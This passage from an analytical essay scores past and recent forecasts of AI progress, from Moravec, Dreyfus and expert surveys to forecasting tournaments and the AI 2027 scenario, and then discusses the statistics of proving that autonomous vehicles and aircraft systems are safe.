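Two of the three predictions came from the roboticist Hans Moravec and the other from the AI scientist David Waltz. According to *Timeline of AI timelines*, Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010. The forecast failed because human-level AI had not arrived by 2016, the latest date the 30% rule allowed. Its error, measured from 2010, is at least +16 years. By 2010 the fastest computers had passed his estimate of the brain's computing power, but nobody knew how to make one think like a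 person. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) object that arguments from computing power work only if the forecaster has shown that AI needs no new ideas, which many forecasters don't do.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge also relied on hardware trends. In 1993 he predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He named the years because a critic had complained that AI enthusiasts had already been promising it within thirty years for three decades. The range he gave has not yet ended.

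### What the sceptics got wrong

The best-known early critic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whom RAND hired to evaluate Newell and Simon's work. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) divided intelligent activity into four kinds and argued that programmers could automate only two. He argued that significant progress on the other two would require an entirely different sort of computer, of which the brain was the only existing example.

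According to *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, Dreyfus claimed that no computer could yet play a decent game of chess, which was true in 1965. People often claim he said that a computer would never play good chess. A program called Mac Hack beat him in 1967, but that didn't prove him wrong. His division of activities into four kinds is harder to defend, because he placed chess among those that needed a different sort of computer, and Deep Blue, which played it well, was a digital computer.

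Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus was largely right about the AI methods of the 1960s, and that Dreyfus often used "digital computer" to mean one programmed with those methods. That reading makes his claims about language more defensible, because translation software became good only after programmers stopped writing the rules by hand and let systems learn from examples. His claims about chess don't benefit, since Deep Blue relied heavily on search, which AI researchers were already using in the 1960s.

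Dreyfus was still dismissive almost fifty years later, when chess programs were already much stronger than any human player. He refused Müller and Bostrom's invitation to take part in a survey on the future of AI, citing "the failure of all work in AI".

Another critic, the librarian Mortimer Taube, argued in 1961 that translation requires intuition, which computers couldn't have. Millions of people now use machine translation. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI, 50 of 123 survey respondents said machines would never be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. That forecast could still turn out false, but nobody will ever be able to confirm it.

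Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1963 that he didn't expect spectacular results from simulated networks of nerve cells within "the next decade or two" without a breakthrough in understanding the brain. He was right, since such networks had little practical success before the mid-1980s. He also thought that first-rate translation would need some notion of meaning and might take some time. Shannon's sceptical forecasts were better than those of Dreyfus and Taube, partly because he predicted how long progress would take and didn't declare any task impossible.

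### Ninety-five dated predictions

Armstrong and Sotala tested the common joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. They used 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had collected from the literature since 1950 for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of these predictions, 95 gave a date for human-level AI or something close to it.

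Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if the forecaster gave a year with a 50% probability, he took that year. This required some judgement. AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts of AI, points out in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could end up fifty years apart, although the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

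Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 predictions as expert, and 21 of these (34%) were for human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. So were 13 of the 33 other predictions (39%). Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones, and that both looked like the 15 that had already failed. They also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives, and rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

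Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts and non-experts was mistaken because they had misread a spreadsheet column, as Grace (2016) found in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. So Moravec, Good and three others appeared in both groups, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

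The table gives Armstrong's new figures, which Grace published, alongside median dates from AI Impacts. "AGI researchers" are people who work directly on artificial general intelligence.

| Group | Predictions 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
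| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups' predictions differ, although the medians for futurists and others are each based on only six people. The difference doesn't show which group is more accurate. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it, so the early dates from AGI researchers may reflect who joins the field more than what they learn there.

In *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, AI Impacts also disputes the comparison with failed forecasts. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. By 2012, all three ten-year forecasts would have failed, but only two of the twenty-year forecasts and one of the thirty-year forecasts. Failed forecasts should therefore have shorter time horizons, on average, than the full set, even if forecasters' habits never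 change. If the two sets have similar horizons, the later forecasts probably differ from the earlier ones.

A more direct comparison by AI Impacts supports part of Armstrong and Sotala's suspicion. Forecasts from before and after 2000 put human-level AI a similar number of years away, but the six from before 1980 were more optimistic. All six were shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%, of the time.

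Forecasters who keep predicting human-level AI the same number of years away are not necessarily ignoring the evidence. Someone who thinks it has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year will always see a 50% chance of its arrival within about 23 years, because 0.97²³ is roughly 0.5. That view could have been as reasonable in 2010 as in 1990.

### Why the boldest predictions survive

Most early AI papers included no opinion on how quickly the field would reach human-level AI, according to Muehlhauser. Researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it, and later writers had less reason to quote them. In 1960, for example, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider predicted a long partnership between people and computers. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone wouldn't do much thinking of military significance before 1980. He suggested the partnership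 might last 15 years, but said it could last 10 or 500.

*Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, by AI Impacts, estimates how much public predictions skew toward early dates because people with exciting predictions are more likely to publicize them. It compares public statements with surveys, which also include researchers who have nothing exciting to say. Surveys give later dates, by less than a decade at a very rough estimate. The comparison can't correct for optimists being more likely to enter the field, since they answer surveys too.

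About 70% of the forecasts in the version of the MIRI collection that Muehlhauser examined came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Many of these people read and influenced each other, so their forecasts provide much less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would.

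### The survey of 2012–13

Müller and Bostrom avoided some of these problems by choosing whom to ask. They invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 replied. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a system that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents gave the years by which they thought such a system had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming no major disruption held back science.

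| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All (medians) | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The AGI group, which supplied 42% of the replies, strongly influenced the headline date of 2040. The other groups' medians were eight to ten years later. Müller and Bostrom also left out anyone who answered "never", which made the medians too early. Twenty-eight people gave that answer at the 90% level.

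People who thought the question silly, as Dreyfus did, may also have been less likely to reply. To check, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied, but only three then answered, which was too few to tell. Müller and Bostrom later acknowledged that they should have defined "most professions". A machine could do most kinds of job in a country without being able to do the jobs that most people have.

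### Too early, or wrong about what would follow

Some forecasters named a task that machines did eventually master. Simon and Newell's prediction about chess, for example, came true 29 years late.

Others assumed that mastering one task would bring general ability. Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, who recall that young AI researchers in the 1950s and 1960s thought the principles behind great chess would explain all intelligent behaviour. Deep Blue showed that they don't, because it could beat Kasparov but couldn't hold a conversation. This idea would have been wrong even with a later date, so its error can't be measured in years.

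Combining separate abilities is also hard. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, gives the example of a customer service job that needs both language and perception. Even if one system is good at language and another at perception, an engineer may not be able to combine them into one that does the job.

Large language models have since made this less of an obstacle, as one system can now translate, write software and interpret pictures. Developers train these models largely to predict text, and many of their abilities come from that training. The early researchers may have been partly right that one task could lead to many others, but they chose the wrong task.

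AI's abilities are still uneven. The machine in Darrach's article was supposed to read Shakespeare, tell a joke, play office politics and grease a car. A chatbot can do the first two, but no robot could replace an ordinary car mechanic.

### What can be scored in late 2026

| Forecast | Date | Result by October 2026 | Signed timing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Failed | at least +46 |
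| Minsky, 1967: few compartments of intellect left to people | about 1997 | Failed on time, arguably true now | up to +29 if today's systems count |
| Good, 1970: ultraintelligent machine | about 1994 | Failed | at least +32 |
| Michie's poll, 1972: adult human level (median) | 2022 | Depends on the definition | at least +4 if today's systems don't count |
| Moravec, 1988: human-level AI | 2010 | Failed | at least +16 |
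| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Still open | none yet |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13: 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2040 | Not yet due | none yet |
| Dreyfus, 1965: chess needs a different sort of computer | none | Wrong by 1997 | none |
| Shannon, 1963: no spectacular results soon from neural networks | 1973–83 | Right | none |

Respondents to the survey gave a 10% chance that machines could do most human professions by 2022. Machines couldn't by then, so a 10% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.01. A 1% forecast would have scored only slightly better, so this result is weak evidence about the respondents' skill.

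Minsky's forecast and the poll are hard to score because nobody agreed in advance on a test. A scorer who judges AI by written exams might say it has already reached the adult human level, but one who expects it to learn an unfamiliar job and do it unsupervised for a year would probably disagree. Even in programming, where AI is especially strong, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) still treats full automation as a future event. Its test for that is whether a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

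## AI surveys and tournaments whose questions have come due

Most early forecasts of human-level AI came from individuals, and nobody had agreed beforehand how to score them. Since 2016, researchers have asked large groups of people precisely worded questions about AI and recorded their probabilities. Enough of these questions have come due to compare the answers with events. On the whole, forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve at text, code and mathematics, and overestimated how fast robots would improve. But few of the forecasts looked as far as ten years ahead, and many concerned tests with known answers, which are easier for a machine than a job is.

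### Thirty-two tasks

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers in May and June 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading conferences the year before, and 352 replied. Among other things, they asked when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Each person judged only four tasks, so some tasks received as few as 24 answers.

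These were forecasts of capability. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the wording, which defined a task as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it within a year of deciding to try. About half the respondents estimated the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The rest estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

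In February 2023, Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, checked the forecasts of respondents who had answered with years. He judged that AI had publicly done 10 of the 32 tasks (90% confidence interval 7 to 15), while the respondents' median answers implied about 9. The survey's definition of "feasible" allowed a laboratory a year to do the work, so he compared what AI had done by early 2023 with the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey.

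He calculated a Brier score of 0.21 by rounding the forecast for each task down to the last probability whose date had passed, or using 10% if none of the dates had passed.

| Probability credited | Tasks | Happened | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 6.80, or 0.21 per task |

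Levermore also tested how the respondents would have scored if they had expected everything sooner or later. The score worsened to 0.29 when he divided all their dates by 1.5, and to about 0.27 when he multiplied them by 1.5. He concluded that the experts had done fairly well and that people should trust their remaining forecasts slightly more.

That is fair about the total, but the respondents showed little sign of knowing which tasks would come first. Someone who gave all 32 tasks the same 28% chance, which also implies nine successes, would have scored 0.22. Levermore worried that his rounding had penalised the experts, but drawing a straight line between their stated dates also gives them 0.22. Shuffling the forecasts among the tasks gave him a much worse score, 0.31, but he shuffled them only once, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. Four of the eight tasks that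 the respondents gave at least a 50% chance had been achieved, compared with six of the other 24. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

Levermore's impression was that AI had advanced faster than expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. Probabilities read off the same straight lines support this. Of the five tasks that involved answering questions, writing an essay or programming, respondents expected one or two to be feasible, and AI had done four. Of the seven game-playing tasks, they expected about three, and AI had done only one, poker. AI had done none of the three robot tasks, though respondents had expected less than one.

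Some of the failures at games may reflect laboratories' priorities more than the limits of AI. The respondents gave a 90% chance that by mid-2022 a program could beat the best human players at new levels of *Angry Birds*, a phone game about knocking down towers with a catapult. Levermore found no sign that one had. But he could observe only what laboratories had done in public, while the respondents were forecasting what laboratories could do if they tried, and a large AI company has little to gain from winning at *Angry Birds*. In *StarCraft 2*, a war game, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league in 2019, but it read units' positions from data supplied by the game. The question required it to play from video of the screen, so Levermore marked this as a failure too.

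### The same tasks ten years on

The survey reached its ten-year mark in mid-2026, so many more of its forecast dates have now passed. The table shows the error for eight of the tasks, measured from the year by which the median respondent gave a 50% chance. For three of them, Levermore's 2023 check gives only a limit on the error.

| Task | Year with a 50% chance | What happened | Signed timing error |
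|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | The program Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019 | 0 |
| Write a school history essay that earns high marks | 2023 | GPT-4 got the top grade in an American history exam in 2023 | 0 |
| Write simple programs in Python | 2026 | Several AI systems did by 2022 | −4 or lower |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2026 | Done by February 2023 | −3 or lower |
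| Match the best students in the Putnam competition | 2051 | DeepSeek reported a higher score than any student's in 2025 | −26 |
| Beat the best players at *Angry Birds* | 2020 | Not done by February 2023 | at least +3 |
| Beat the best *StarCraft 2* players from video | 2021 | Not done by February 2023 | at least +2 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | late 2021 | Robots shown in 2024 and 2025 were much slower | at least +4 |

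The largest error by far concerns the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest for American and Canadian undergraduates. The median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of matching the best entrants by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2051. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, compared with 90 for the best student. Because the score was self-reported and the solutions were already online, a strict scorer might wait for a result obtained under exam conditions. Waiting another year or two would only slightly reduce the 26-year error.

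Respondents who gave probabilities instead of years did no better at forecasting when a computer would match the best young mathematicians. Their median was a 5% chance within ten years, for a Brier score of (0.05 − 1)² = 0.90. These machine learning researchers gave a 55% chance, eleven times as high, that a robot would match a shop worker at folding laundry by 2026. Albright found a similar contrast in older forecasts, as did Kott and Perconti.

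The group's ten-year accuracy depends on which half of its forecasts is scored. The organisers randomly assigned people to give either probabilities or dates. Although the two questions are logically equivalent, the ten-year probabilities add up to about 13 feasible tasks out of 32, while the dates imply about 18. AI had done ten of the tasks by February 2023, and the essay and the Putnam bring the total to at least twelve. AI has also improved a lot since 2023 at tasks such as translation and reading aloud, so the estimate of 13 is probably too low. Judging whether 18 is too high would require checking whether each remaining task is feasible.

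### A contest in 2021 and a tournament in 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, arranged for paid forecasters to predict AI's scores on four benchmarks, sets of tasks that researchers use to compare systems. One was MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best system then scored 6.9%. The forecasters' median prediction for June 2022 was 12.7%, but on the last day of that month Google announced a model that scored 50.3%. The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, where they expected 57% and the best system reached about 67%. They overestimated progress on only one benchmark, which tested whether a system could recognise pictures altered to fool it.

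The forecasters underestimated the MATH score by a factor of four, even though they were looking only ten months ahead. A lack of knowledge about AI doesn't explain the error, since Steinhardt, who works in the field, had expected even slower progress.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. By mid-2025 the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

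One of those questions concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main world contest for school pupils. AI systems reached the standard for a gold medal in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%, so their Brier scores are:

superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95

specialists: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84

Both Brier scores are far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have received. One surprise is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 forecasts. But the participants also underestimated how well AI would do on three benchmarks.

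| Result by mid-2025 | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold medal | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Brier scores for the three benchmarks would be misleading because the participants were forecasting a number, and the organisers could work out the probability of the actual result only after they knew it. Even a perfect forecaster will often see a result that looked unlikely beforehand, but should be too high about as often as too low. Here both groups were too low every time. All four results depended on large language models improving quickly, so they are closer to one big surprise than to four independent ones.

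The specialists were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on green technology, because they expected faster progress in both fields. This may be why the two groups were almost equally accurate overall. By 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity still cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists.

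Individual participants easily beat a sample of educated members of the public but did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the recent trend. The median of all the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts. Weak evidence suggests that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. This is better evidence for extending trends than Mullins's comparison of methods, because here people and rules answered the same questions. But the Forecasting Research Institute points out that the choice of questions favored the rules, since many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

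The organisers had also hoped to use short-run accuracy to learn whose views on the distant future to trust. If the most accurate forecasters had agreed about the risk of human extinction by 2100, for example, others would have had some reason to adopt their estimate. But the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk were all close to zero. A superforecaster who was badly wrong about the olympiad, or a specialist who was slightly less wrong, may still be right about long-run risk.

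### A scenario that looked too fast

Some forecasters have expected AI to advance faster than it has. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027 and soon afterwards build systems far beyond human ability. When the first predictions came due, Lifland and Kokotajlo put real progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to "more like 75%".

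If those rates had continued, an event the scenario placed in April 2027, 24 months after publication, would have happened between December 2027 at the higher rate (24/0.75 = 32 months) and May 2028 at the lower (about 37 months). That is a small delay for such an extreme forecast, but the two men were grading their own work, and the boldest predictions had not yet come due.

In November 2026 Kokotajlo and his co-authors moved their forecasts earlier. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR is right, AI is speeding up research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. In August Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that before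 2029 a company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones. He and his co-authors now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress.

Both judgements could be right, since AI can be less capable than the scenario predicted and still speed up research more than it predicted. But there is little public evidence for the new one. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company removed the most important evidence from the published report, saying it could help competitors. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.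 METR also measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests, the kind of task on which AI has repeatedly beaten expectations.

The forecasters' dates moved by more than a year in three months, mostly because of one report. That may be the right response to important news, but it means anyone checking their record has to choose which month's forecast to score.

### Every task, or every job

The researchers who ran the 2016 survey have repeated it three times. Each time they asked when there would be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, which they called "full automation of labour". AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the four surveys.

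| When people answered | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 (published September 2026) | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The date for every task hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gave it as 2059, which the team later recalculated as 2060. The date then moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. If the newest date is right, the 2016 forecast will have been 19 years too late and will fail the 30% rule, which allows an error of 13 or 14 years either way. Later respondents could also be wrong, and may simply have been reacting to an exciting year.

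The latest survey's answers were also more than 18 months old when it appeared, and only about 10% of the researchers invited had replied, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026). The survey team invited people who had published at six academic venues. Leading AI companies now publish less at those venues, so their staff are probably under-represented.

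The gap between the two columns is much harder to explain than the changes within them. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better than people can presumably do every job. The date for every task should therefore be the later of the two, but it is 56 years earlier in the newest survey and 69 years earlier in the 2023 survey. The 2016 answers were even stranger. People who gave probabilities put the chance of machines doing every task within twenty years at 10%, but the chance of their doing every occupation at 0.01%. Among those who gave years, the median was 40 years for every task but 50 for the job of AI researcher alone.

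Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, don't know the cause but suggest several. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that nothing would seriously disrupt science. Before answering about all occupations, people also had to consider four jobs and name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, which may have reminded them of difficulties. Some may not have thought of physical work until they read the word "occupation". Others may have estimated when employers would use the machines, although they were told to consider only feasibility.

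A recent mistake makes this last explanation more plausible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's definition requires only capability. Language models wrote most of the report's first draft and people checked it, so both the models and the checkers seem to have misread the question the way Grace and colleagues feared respondents had.

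The forecast date also depends on whether people are asked for years or for probabilities. In 2023, machines had a 50% chance of doing every task within 17 years according to people who gave years, but within 34 years according to those who gave probabilities for fixed years. The published figure of 2047 combines the two, and Grace and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind of question produces better forecasts. A newspaper could therefore have used this one survey to report that AI researchers expected machines to surpass people in about 2040, 2057 or 2116. The last date comes from asking about occupations instead of tasks. Dates for tasks have received far more coverage, according to AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, which combines the task and occupation forecasts into one estimate.

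Under the 30% rule, the researchers' forecast of 2047 would succeed if the event came between about 2040 and 2054, and their forecast of 2116 would succeed if it came between 2088 and 2144. If both describe much the same event, at most one can succeed, and both would fail if it came in 2070, for example.

### The expert panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers new questions every month. Its members include computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and forecasters with good track records. Regular surveys should eventually produce a much better record than occasional ones, but few of the panel's forecasts have come due.

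In April and May 2026 the panel forecast when AI would exceed the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If it does arrive by then, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' overall chance of arrival by 2050 is therefore only about 40% (half of 80%), and it reaches 50% in a later year.

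The panel's organisers initially misworded one of its results. They had asked members to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid progress" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. They reported this as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen, then corrected it after a reader pointed out the error, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, their announcement of the panel. The two can differ greatly, because someone certain that 23% of the panel will choose the scenario should give almost no chance that a majority will.

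A few of the panel's answers will be easier to check. Portfolio reports that the experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast is 10%. The median expert also expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. If the experts are too cautious again, as they were about the olympiad, the executives' forecasts will look better than the carmakers' did ten years earlier.

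### Tests, work and time

One objection to drawing broad conclusions from these results is that benchmarks are easier than work. Benchmark questions have known answers, and developers can train a system on thousands of similar ones. Employees often have to work out which question to answer. Sarma and colleagues note that the best systems often reach top scores on a leading benchmark within two years of its release, and that test questions sometimes leak into training data. Scores can therefore rise faster than a system's usefulness, regardless of how long firms take to adopt it.

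This is a good reason not to base a forecast about jobs on the tournament's errors, but it does little to excuse the forecasters, who knew they were predicting benchmark scores and could have allowed for it. The participants in 2022 had even more warning than Steinhardt's forecasters, because Google announced its score of 50.3% on MATH as the tournament was starting, yet they still expected too little progress. The forecasters were too optimistic about the laundry task, which was also narrow and easy to specify, so the ease of specifying a task doesn't explain the whole pattern.

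The short horizons are a more serious limitation. Steinhardt's contest covered ten months, the tournament's resolved questions covered at most three years, and Levermore's scoring covered five and a half. None of these is long-range, and the tournament's results showed no link between accuracy over three years and any particular view of the next eighty. Levermore said he had found no evidence either way on whether good short-term forecasters are also good long-term forecasters. The error on the Putnam suggests that the longest forecasts can be wrong by decades, but the Putnam is a single task, and one that AI happened to achieve early. The results can't yet include tasks that people expected AI to achieve in 35 years but that will really take 100.

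Some forecasts in the 2016 survey avoid both problems, because Grace and colleagues also asked about whole occupations. Their respondents expected AI to be able to drive a lorry better than a person by 2027, work in a shop by 2031 and perform surgery by 2053. The lorry forecast was made eleven years ahead, so it counts as long-range, and driving a lorry is a paid job. Scorers will still have to decide whether a machine that drives well on a Texas motorway can do a lorry driver's job, including in snow and at the loading dock.

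## Why use lags behind ability, and whether AI shortens the lag

Even if AI can drive a lorry better than a person by 2027, as respondents to the 2016 survey expected, haulage firms won't replace their drivers that year. Someone will first have to show that the lorries are safe, work out how to handle the parts of the job besides driving, decide what the remaining staff should do, and rearrange depots and contracts around the machines. Delays like these explain much of the gap between ability and use in the earlier forecasts. AI has shortened the time people take to try a new tool, but there is much less evidence that their output changes sooner.

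### Proving that a machine is safe

Ruling out a rare failure takes a very long time. If a machine fails with probability r on each trial, its chance of getting through n trials without failing is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−rn) when r is small. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below r, a tester needs so many trials that a machine failing at rate r would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

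e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05)/r ≈ 3/r

Showing that a machine fails less than once in 100 trials takes about 300 trials without a failure. Showing that an aircraft system fails catastrophically less than once per billion flight hours takes 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, which a hundred aircraft flying day and night would need about 3,400 years to complete.

Butler and Finelli (1993), at NASA's Langley Research Center, considered a stricter limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or about 10 billion hours, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Even with 10,000 copies of the system on test, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

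They also considered whether engineers could fix faults as they found them and extrapolate the trend in reliability. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the standard after 23 repairs. But finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years, because the faults that survive longest rarely show up.

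Testing is much quicker if a system makes few decisions and testers can replay them rapidly. If a program receives one input a day and can be tested on each in a tenth of a second, testing it to the same standard takes about 1.3 years. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so they don't benefit from this. Medical scan software does, because researchers can run it on thousands of stored images in an afternoon, provided they know the right answers.

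For cars, the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the rule gives 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If driverless cars do kill people, but less often than human drivers do, the distance needed to show the difference is:

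n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(H − λ))²

H is the human death rate per mile, and λ is the cars' true rate. The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference. n is about 11 billion miles for cars that are 20% safer than people, and 215 billion for cars that are 5% safer.

These distances are less impractical now than they were in 2016. At the pace of its latest quarter in California, Waymo would drive 275 million miles in about two years, though 11 billion would take 85 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so Waymo's study of 56.7 million miles could provide some evidence about them. It could provide almost none about deaths, because human drivers would be expected to cause only about 0.6 deaths over that distance. Companies also keep changing their software, so it is unclear how many of the old miles still count.

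### Getting by without proof

Airliners fly and Waymo carries passengers, so in practice nobody waits for proof of this kind. Engineers have several ways to reduce the burden.

Redundancy is one way to make a system more reliable than its parts. An aircraft can carry three computers and act on the majority vote. If each gives a wrong answer once in a million runs, and they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same run is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion. At one run per second, the system would fail about once in 90 million hours, but testers would only have to check that each computer fails less than once in a million runs.

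Assuming independent failures is reasonable for parts that wear out in separate boxes with separate power supplies, but not for software, because three copies of a program contain the same mistakes. Having separate teams write the three programs helps less than it might seem. In an experiment described by Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict.

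Engineers can also prove mathematically that a design meets its specification. Johnson and Butler point out in *Design for Validation* that this is practical only if engineers design the system for it and limit the number of interacting parts. The specification also has to be right, and nobody can write a complete one for recognising a pedestrian.

A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion for safety engineers, objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions first, so safe miles add to confidence that engineers already have. The criticism is fair, but the contributor concedes that strong claims are still hard to prove and depend heavily on how much confidence was justified at the start.

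Staged release limits the harm while evidence builds up. A fleet of self-driving cars twice as dangerous as human drivers would cause about 0.2 deaths on average over 10 million miles, so its operator could find many serious faults before putting large numbers of people at risk. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies of this kind, along with rules that regulators revise as results come in. Waymo's growth from the Phoenix suburbs to 15 markets roughly followed this pattern. Staged release is slow, though, because each stage has to last long enough for problems to appear.

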